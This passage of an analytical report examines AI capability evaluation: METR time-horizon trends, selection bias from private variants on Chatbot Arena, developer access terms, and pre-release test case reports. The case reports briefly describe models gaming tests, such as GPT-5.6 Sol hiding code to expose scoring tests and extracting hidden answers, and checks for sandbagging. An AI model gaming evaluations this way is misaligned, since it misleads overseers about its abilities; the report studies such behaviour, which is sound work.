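so the whole line moves up without changing its slope. The doubling time stays the same, while a forecast is off by the full factor. Only errors that differ between old and new models can change the slope. ErnestScribbler names one that can't be checked without more data from METR, which is that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. Their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and that would mostly affect the newest models.

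This reanalysis is good evidence that errors in the human task times don't explain the exponential trend. It varies those times but not the list of models, so it doesn't test how the trend changes when a model is left out.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead changed the curve that links human time to difficulty. They used 26 models and all 228 tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and their curves predicted held-out results better than the version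 of METR's method they used as a baseline.

The flat stretch may help explain the large revisions to GPT-4. If a model does about as well on 4-minute tasks as on 10-minute ones, changing a few tasks can greatly shift the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The two GPT-4 versions not only had unstable horizons but also had high leverage, because they were the oldest models in the trend from 2023.

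The choice of curve also determines how leaving out a model affects the results. METR fits each model separately, so deleting one changes the trend line but not the other models' horizons. Nguyen and Fithian fit all the models together, as Epoch AI does for its index, so deleting one can slightly change the others' scores.

### Anthropic's trend with models removed

A trend for a single developer has fewer points, so the choice of models matters more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses unpublished and public information to estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the interval for this speedup at roughly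 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders have had to work from the chart METR published.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw that chart in several ways, including with public models only and with Opus models only. In one version, dprkay left out the Sonnet models and let the line jump upward when the more powerful Mythos models appeared. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before it. Starting the faster period ten weeks later made it 1.69 times.

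dprkay changed both the set of models and the shape of the line, so the difference between 1.63 and 2 can't be attributed to the Sonnet models alone. A jump accounts for some of the progress that would appear as a steeper slope in a line with only a bend. To isolate the effect of the missing models, one would have to remove them from METR's version without adding a jump.

When Mythos was left out as well, the recent slope instead rose to 34.8 index points a year, compared with 29 on METR's line. dprkay points out that this rate can't last alongside the slower Mythos trend, because the Opus models would soon catch up with Mythos. Using Mythos to help train the newer Opus models may explain part of the rapid rise.

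The two slower estimates are inside METR's interval, so they don't contradict its conclusion that progress has accelerated. dprkay thinks the rate is now about double, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. dprkay also considers that the pattern may be noise, because the error bars on the individual scores are large.

### The best of 27 private variants

A model can be missing from published results because nobody tested it, because an analyst removed it, or because its developer tested many versions and published only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this last practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to give each model a rating similar to a chess player's.

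Singh and colleagues studied 2 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Some developers had tested many private variants before a release and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 variants there in a single month before it launched Llama 4.

Suppose that all 27 variants were equally good, and that each one's rating was its true value plus independent random error. Any one variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does is

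1 − 0.9772²⁷ ≈ 46%.

On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations above the true value, even though no variant is better than another.

| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.54 standard deviations |
| 27 | 2.00 standard deviations |
| 50 | 2.25 standard deviations |

A developer that tests 27 variants leads an equally good competitor that tests three by an average of 1.15 standard deviations. An index that uses a model's highest score across effort settings creates a similar but smaller advantage.

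The size of this effect in rating points depends on the noise. In its reply, Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, discusses two entries for the same model, which scored 1069, plus or minus 27, and 1054, plus or minus about 20. If these are 95% intervals, the standard deviations are roughly 10 to 14 points, so the best of 27 scores would be about 20 to 28 points too high.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a much larger gain of more than 100 points from a simulation, but Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The objection is fair because the gain is proportional to the spread, and the standard deviation would have to be about 50 points for the best of 27 variants to gain 100. Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Noise alone could plausibly explain that figure. With 3,000 votes against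 equally good opponents, random error would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best of 50 variants would gain about 14.

But private variants may differ in quality, in which case some of the winner's lead is genuine, and a developer that releases the winner has earned that part of its score. Arena makes this argument and says that helping developers find their best model is good. The argument depends on the developer releasing the version that won. As the programmer Simon Willison recounts, the Llama 4 entry that did so well on the leaderboard was not the model Meta released. Customers therefore couldn't get even the genuine part of the lead.

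Arena also argues that the bias disappears as new users vote, but it shrinks slowly if the earlier votes still count. A variant chosen for its lucky score after 2,000 votes keeps half of the bias after another 2,000. Arena said it would mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The best of exactly ten would get no label, despite an average excess of 1.54 standard deviations.

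Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to about three private variants at a time. Arena denies favoritism and says that any developer can test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that Arena has always published results only for public models. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and several of the paper's contributors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The calculation doesn't depend on whether access was fair. If every developer tested 27 equally good variants, the ranking would be fair on average, but each developer's best score would still be too high.

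Arena also removes public models, which can affect the ratings of those that remain. Singh and colleagues found that it had retired 205 of the 243 public models without notice, while its code officially listed only 47 as retired. A model's rating depends on which opponents it beat and how strong they were. A retired model faces no new opponents or new kinds of questions, so its rating becomes increasingly out of date. If Arena retires enough models, few recent comparisons connect the old ones to the new, and their relative positions become unreliable. Open models are the most affected, making up 64% of those retired without notice.

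## Access agreements and government requests: who may test a model before release

Only the developer can let an outsider test a model before its release. Developers attach terms to that permission, and each term affects what readers can conclude from the results. In 2026 governments began to influence access too. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until American officials had reviewed them.

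### The terms and their effects

An agreement has to specify which snapshot the evaluator gets. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it gave outside assessors of o3 both early snapshots and the final launch candidates. An early snapshot leaves more time for testing, but the developer may keep training the model, in which case the results describe a version that no customer will use. A launch candidate is much closer to the released model but tends to arrive late. An evaluator with both can test the early snapshot thoroughly, then repeat some of the tasks on the later one to check whether the results hold.

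The developer may supply the model with or without its safeguards. If a model with safeguards refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 45 of the other 60, it scores 45%, but without the refusals it might have solved anywhere from 45 to 85 tasks. Testing with safeguards shows what a customer could do without bypassing them, while testing without safeguards shows what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a way around its refusals.

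Developers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. Access to the full reasoning helps an evaluator work out why a model failed. The task may have been too hard, a tool may have broken, or the model may have suspected a test and held back, and the score is the same in each case. Without the reasoning, the evaluator has to guess the cause from the model's actions, though even the full reasoning isn't a complete record of what the model is doing.

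The length of access matters because elicitation is slow. METR's usual process takes at least one to two weeks. In 2025 METR had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and expected that more elicitation would have raised their scores. A short test is therefore better evidence that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because a model that fails during three days of testing may still succeed after customers have tried for three months.

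METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and tokens from developers. This removes a large expense, since one run of the Artificial Analysis index on Fable 5.2 would cost at least $16,700 at list prices. METR's money comes from donations, including some from Britain's AISI, but it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A developer can stop supplying free tokens, however, and METR would then have to pay for the tests or drop them.

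The remaining terms may give the developer the right to review the report, remove parts of it, delay it or block it. Blocking distorts the public record most. Suppose evaluators test ten models and find something worrying in four. If developers block half of the worrying reports, readers see eight reports, two of them worrying, and the apparent rate falls from 40% to 25%. Because the developers blocked only worrying reports, readers can't correct the rate without knowing how many they blocked.

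If the developer redacts the reports, all ten still appear, but readers may be unable to check the conclusions. How much this matters depends on what the developer removes. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that none of them affected METR's conclusions. A delayed report can still be complete, but if it comes out a month after release, it can't help anyone decide whether to release the model.

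### Who chooses the models

METR's list of model evaluation reports shows how much its coverage depends on companies' cooperation. Of the 15 reports from March 2023 to September 2026, METR marks 12 as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. The 12 partnership reports all cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could test without permission because their weights are open. None of the 15 covers a Google model, although METR has tested Google models for its time-horizon chart and Google DeepMind has taken part in a METR pilot.

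METR can choose which public models to test, but for internal models it has tried to replace case-by-case choices with a rule. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, along with the models' full reasoning and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and it designed the exercise to be repeated periodically regardless of release dates.

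A rule that the company must offer its most capable model for testing prevents it from choosing a weaker one to get better-looking results, as long as the company applies the rule honestly. But "most capable" can be ambiguous when one model is best at coding and another at biology, and an outsider may not know which other models the company has. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

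In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to Syzov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026, in Ukrainian). Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

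METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Access like this makes it harder for a developer to hide a model from the evaluator. In an ordinary evaluation, the developer hands over a model and the evaluator may never learn about the others. An evaluator inside the company can find out which models exist and ask to examine one the developer didn't offer. METR's staff can therefore presumably choose among the models they can reach, but Anthropic still decides how much access they get. Six people also have to divide their time between models, incidents and the company's safety practices.

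METR had less favorable terms for the assessment of research speed it published on November 5. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the October categories. Anthropic said its extensive redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redacted evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

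Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will have about as much access as an employee, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Many details of how the evaluators will work are undecided, and no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

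OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. The choice of models therefore depends partly on what OpenAI and the assessor agree in advance. Outsiders may have a lot of freedom within that scope. OpenAI has described its earlier external testing as open-ended work in which teams use their own methods, though this freedom doesn't help if the most important model is outside the scope.

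| Arrangement | Who decides which models the evaluator examines | What the developer can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR tests of public models without company involvement | METR | Nothing by agreement |
| METR's pilot, February to March 2026 | A rule (the most capable internal models), which the company applies | Decide which non-public information METR may disclose |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Presumably METR, among the models its team can reach | Redact narrow categories, with no veto |
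| OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 | OpenAI and each assessor, through the agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's October proposal for assessing the risk of losing control of AI would make such differences easier to see. It covers whether training may hide signs of worse misbehavior, whether a company's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR wants evaluators to disclose redactions and limits on scope, and to say whether the findings depend significantly on what the developer removed.

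Disclosing scope especially helps readers judge coverage. If a report covers two of a company's models, readers need to know whether the company had two or ten that fitted the question, and whether the evaluator left out the others by choice or because the company refused access. METR had already begun to judge redactions publicly in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed both the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's stated reasons for them.

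### The American framework and British access

Until the summer of 2026, American developers decided for themselves who could use their most powerful models early. Anthropic, for example, chose the first organizations to receive Mythos Preview. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had started deciding which companies and other organizations could have the newest models. The administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6, but a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

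President Trump also ordered a testing framework on June 2, and the White House finished it by the early-August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework covers assessments of how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. The assessments take place before the models become widely available, and participation is voluntary for developers.

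Even a developer that submits every model gets only a cybersecurity assessment this way, not a test of biological knowledge or the ability to work unsupervised for days. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of September 10, so outsiders couldn't check which models count as frontier models, which snapshot developers should submit or whether anyone will publish the results.

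Two weeks later, the framework looked less clearly voluntary. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI has typically tested such models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that this time the White House had asked both companies to wait until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and neither company had confirmed it to Kelly's publication when the article appeared.

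A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a more specific reason: the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. If a new model can find flaws in government software, officials have good reason to fix those flaws before more people can use the model. But this reason became much weaker on September 22, when the models went on sale.

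AISI therefore appears to have missed the chance to test Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before release. It may have missed at least one more model, since Kelly says this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. AISI could still test the three named models as a customer after release, but that would be too late to warn a developer before launch. It would also still need the developer's help to test a version without safeguards.

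Opus 5.5 had at least one other outside test, by METR in partnership with Anthropic. METR dates the evaluation to the day of release, but its process takes at least a week, so it must have had the model earlier. METR concentrates on autonomy, while AISI also examines the risk of misuse, so one can't simply replace the other. METR lists no report on either of the two OpenAI models.

The right way to treat the missing British results depends on how officials applied the policy. If they delayed every new American model by the same amount, the gap is unrelated to the scores, and the results are missing at random. If they held back the models that were best at hacking for longer because of the threat to US systems, AISI's early results will be missing for the models with the highest scores.

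The dispute was short. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times published a Reuters account of that report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to the report. The reversal removed an obstacle but didn't give AISI a right to test models. Developers could still decide whether to share them, and the administration could presumably repeat its request.

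### Reasons for limiting access

Developers' first reason for limiting access is secrecy. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

Developers have better reasons to keep some kinds of evidence secret than others. A detailed account of why a company's research has sped up could help a competitor speed up its own. A score on a set of hacking tasks shows how strong an unreleased model is, but very little about how the developer trained it. Developers can therefore usually share the results of capability evaluations while protecting their methods.

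Security is another concern, because each evaluator with access to a pre-release model gives attackers another way to reach it. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. The theft could have been much more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that staff had exposed by mistake (METR, 2026). METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, and it spent more on security afterward. Having evaluators work in the developer's offices, on the developer's laptops, reduces this risk but makes them more dependent on the company.

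Developers also want to release models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, by mid-November, about eight weeks later. Two weeks of outside testing would take up a quarter of that time if OpenAI had to wait for the results. Evaluators can shorten the wait by starting on an early snapshot, but it will differ slightly from the released model. Periodic assessments of a company's internal models avoid much of the conflict between testing and release schedules because no launch has to wait for them.

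### Whether access produces good evidence

Critics object that access alone proves little, especially when the company under test grants it. A 2026 Brookings Institution article states this objection in its title, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

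In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence and not just their judgments. Cotra argues that an evaluator's approval means little by itself because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify cleanly. If the evaluator publishes its evidence, other companies can learn from it and outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. Readers can also judge the evaluator's work, which makes it harder for a company to benefit from choosing a friendly evaluator.

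This standard is difficult to meet. Cotra acknowledges that redactions and limited staff time rule out perfect transparency, and that METR left its prompts and code out of a recent investigation's published methods. The standard also conflicts with Anthropic's reason for the November redactions, which was that other companies might learn from the details it removed. Cotra wants companies to learn from such details in each other's work. The conflict is sharpest for evidence about research speed, because evidence about how well safeguards work is less likely to help a competitor build a stronger model.

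The harshest criticism is about independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

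Payment creates a more obvious conflict of interest for Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for the work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR avoids this conflict by refusing payment, but it still needs permission.

METR's published work gives some reason to think it can disagree with Anthropic despite these ties. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version and called a speedup of more than two times plausible. METR read the private version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning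 threshold. The review agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic act on it, whereas the law backs a bank examiner's request for documents, so one public disagreement doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority. The disagreement does show that access on a company's terms can produce findings the company had not published. Other evaluators can check such findings with their own tests if the model later goes on sale, but they can test an internal model only if the developer gives them access too.

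## Case reports: what outside evaluators learned before release

Between August 2025 and November 2026, METR tested at least eight OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release. It mainly wanted to know whether a model could dramatically speed up AI research and development (AI R&D), perhaps by doing most of it without people. Seven of the tests show that METR's methods for answering this question changed a lot over those 15 months.

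| Model and date of results | Version and access, if known | METR's own tasks | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | | Time-horizon set | Visible reasoning, OpenAI's answers to a checklist |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two snapshots | 170 | Visible reasoning, checklist answers, other benchmark scores |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Early snapshot, limited window in March | Time-horizon set | |
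| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | | 38 hard software tasks and a research task | A little information from Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final snapshot and a "railfree" version | Time-horizon set | Full reasoning, scaffold instructions, questionnaire answers |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 10 business days | 3 | 212 benchmark scores, questionnaire, interview, an undisclosed source |
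| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Early snapshot | Mainly one model-training task | Questionnaire, interview |

### The full task set and its ceiling

In August 2025 METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. A modest figure like this is reassuring only if the model showed its full ability. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks for this. First, METR used a language model to review GPT-5's visible reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. Second, OpenAI answered what METR calls an assurance checklist.

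METR published a summary of such answers from OpenAI when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. OpenAI told METR that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. OpenAI also said that it had shared every technique it knew would drastically improve performance, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. An outsider can't easily confirm any of this by testing the model. METR did not verify the answers and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

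The full task set also let METR measure how much its choices about scoring and tasks affected the results. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Counting its cheating as success would have raised the time horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, and dropping seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Dropping those tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same proportion, about 28%, so the newer model stayed slightly ahead.

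METR was less concerned with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than with the models OpenAI might have six months later, since a developer can use a strong model internally well before selling it. METR extended the past trend for OpenAI's models and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable variations on this projection would stay below 20 hours, still less than an AI would need to cause a catastrophe in the ways METR was considering.

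In March 2026, METR tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Anyone who had used the November projection as a guide to the whole frontier would probably have expected too little. A pre-release test of one company's model is weak evidence about other companies' models. The result doesn't refute the projection, which was for OpenAI's models on an older task set, and the 95% interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, includes 13 hours.

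The wide interval also shows how little METR could learn from its tasks about a model this strong. The range from 8.5 to 55 hours spans 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at the 131-day doubling time from METR's January update. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, and that even the enlarged set had few longer ones. METR added the result to its chart on May 8, a month after Anthropic published the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks.

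Mythos Preview also attempted a single research problem, based on unpublished machine-learning work. According to *METR*, a summary page about the outside tests, it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, a gap that chance could easily produce. An experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and implement the insights. Mythos Preview was poor at judging the quality of ideas, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. METR found similar weaknesses in the next two Mythos models.

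### A quick test for an upper limit

For Mythos 5, METR tried a shortcut. An evaluator that only needs to know whether a model is below some level can skip the easy tasks and run the hardest ones. If the model fails 38 independent tasks out of 38, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate on similar tasks is below

1 − 0.05^(1/38) ≈ 7.6%.

Even with six attempts per task, this takes 228 runs instead of about 1,000.

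The shortcut works only if the model fails. METR reports that Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model in METR's tests had solved, and that it generally did better than the early snapshot of Mythos Preview. These successes raised the lower bound on the model's capability, but METR had too few harder tasks to establish an upper bound.

The failures METR did see mostly involved judgment. Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on a separate open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Based on these observations, past trends and a little evidence from Anthropic, METR concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR added that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

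METR still used the full set for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later in June, but the result depended on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use for scoring. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR thinks a scaffold's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. Cheating had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where counting it as success changed the time horizon by a factor of only 1.4 and did not change METR's conclusion.

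### The developer's data as the main evidence

By September, METR was using its own tests as supporting evidence. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic. That information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the company's AI R&D Intel team. A source that METR could not disclose made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

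METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran three tests of its own. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Sunlight requires open-ended research and a written report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation tests reasoning about concepts. METR found that Mythos 5.1 was markedly better at the speedrun than Fable 5 and Opus 5, but below expert level on the other two tests, which require the most judgment. Anthropic included these findings in its system card. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had a similar impression of the model.

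METR was cautious about the speedrun result because it thought Anthropic might have optimized the model's training for similar tasks. This concern would hardly matter for one task in a set of 228, but this evaluation had only three.

METR also suspects that Anthropic's technical staff overestimated how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity. In an earlier Anthropic survey, they reported that the model made them about four times as productive, on average. Anthropic itself estimated that overall progress had less than doubled in speed. METR considered a review of the survey method outside the scope of its assessment.

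METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in a similar way, with another ten business days of access and five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Testing Opus 5.5 alone could not answer the second question, which helps explain why METR wanted more information from inside the company.

METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, the day after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. METR believed Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. It based this mainly on the speedrun and Anthropic's answers in the questionnaire and interview. When the observations appeared in November, METR referred readers to its newer assessment of research speed at Anthropic, which used much more internal information.

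METR's conclusions changed less than its methods.

| Model | METR's main conclusion | Limits METR stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes; small further improvements unlikely to be dangerous | The approach needs considerable work as models improve |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes; low risk from OpenAI's models for six months if trends hold | Unverified assurances; the trend could break |
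| Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable |
| Mythos 5 | Probably can't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting weeks | No upper limit found; more time, tests and information needed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No settled time horizon | The result depends on how METR treats cheating |
| Mythos 5.1 | Probably stronger than public models, but same conclusion about automation as for Mythos 5 | Possible training on similar tasks; real research often has sparser feedback |
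| Mythos 5.2 | Substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks; unlikely to fully automate AI R&D | METR was uncertain; its later assessment used more evidence |

### What the newer format gains and loses

The newer format is fast, and METR dated three assessments between September 1 and 23. But ten business days might have been enough for a full run on Mythos 5.1, so lack of time doesn't entirely explain the change. The shortage of hard tasks probably mattered more, since a full run might well have produced another "at least 16 hours" result.

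Using the developer's scores also lets METR cover far more benchmarks than it could afford to run itself. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost of $494 per benchmark for each model, running one model on 212 benchmarks would cost about $105,000. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks probably cost less than $494 to run, but METR's staff would still have to set up and check every one.

Relying mostly on evidence from the company it is assessing makes METR's assessment less independent. For GPT-5, METR made its own measurement, and OpenAI's assurances gave it reasons to trust the result. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's scores largely replaced such a measurement, so an error in them could carry over into METR's conclusion. Anthropic could also edit METR's draft, although METR approved the final text.

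Spot checks would reduce this problem. If ten of the 212 scores were seriously wrong and METR reran 20 benchmarks chosen at random, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the ten was among them. Spot checks wouldn't reveal a benchmark that Anthropic had left off the list.

METR also no longer had a common scale for comparing models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can be compared directly because both have a time horizon from the same task set. METR reached the same conclusion about automation for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but this shows only that both models are below one threshold. Readers can't tell how much closer to the threshold Mythos 5.1 was, or where GPT-5.6 Sol would fall between the two Mythos models.

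METR has since added longer tasks, so it can again compare public models on a common scale. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The results came out on November 20, about two months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Kinniment and colleagues still describe the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in their title. Even with longer tasks, METR may have to rely on developers' data again when it tests the next models before release.

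### When the released model is stronger

AISI's main hacking tests are narrower than METR's assessments and easier to score, because a model either gets through a simulated computer network or it doesn't. *How good is Mythos?* compares AISI's results for Mythos Preview, which scored 3, and GPT-5.5, which scored 2. No model had completed the harder network, Cooling Tower. If the scores are successes out of ten attempts, two equally good models would get different scores about four times in five, so the one-point difference doesn't show which model is better.

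Some readers thought AISI had tested a special model called GPT-5.5-cyber, but both AISI and OpenAI's system card called the tested model simply GPT-5.5.

AISI tested a preliminary version of Mythos Preview and later the final one, which *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes as a substantial step up. The final version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, AISI's second network, after the preliminary version had failed all ten of its attempts. The difference is unlikely to be luck, because a model with a 30% success rate would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. Anyone who relied on the first test would have believed that no model could yet succeed on Cooling Tower.

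AISI also contributed to Anthropic's latest system card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section on AISI's testing of Mythos 5.2 in the chapter on alignment. This placement suggests that AISI tested how the model behaves, so the section may not help with questions about capability.

### When the released model is weaker

Safeguards can change results in the opposite direction. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. Fable 5.1, the public version, has filters that detect hacking requests, and on most interfaces the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers them instead. The filters consistently blocked Fable 5.1 in the hacking tests, so it performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8. The Mythos 5.1 results therefore greatly overstate the hacking an ordinary Fable customer can do.

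*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organizations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Anthropic also required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, so some evaluators withheld their private test questions. METR's tasks are private too, which may help explain why its chart had no time horizon for Fable 5.

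A pre-release test can provide evidence about the underlying model that others can't check on the public version. OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol would make it easier to relate pre-release results to the public version. METR had both the final snapshot and the "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, so it could run the same tasks on each.

### Models that developers never offered

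METR's series contains no evidence about models that developers withheld, whether because the models' abilities were worrying or because the developers had no plans to sell them. If a company already had a model that could automate AI R&D and had shown it to nobody, METR's seven conclusions would be the same.

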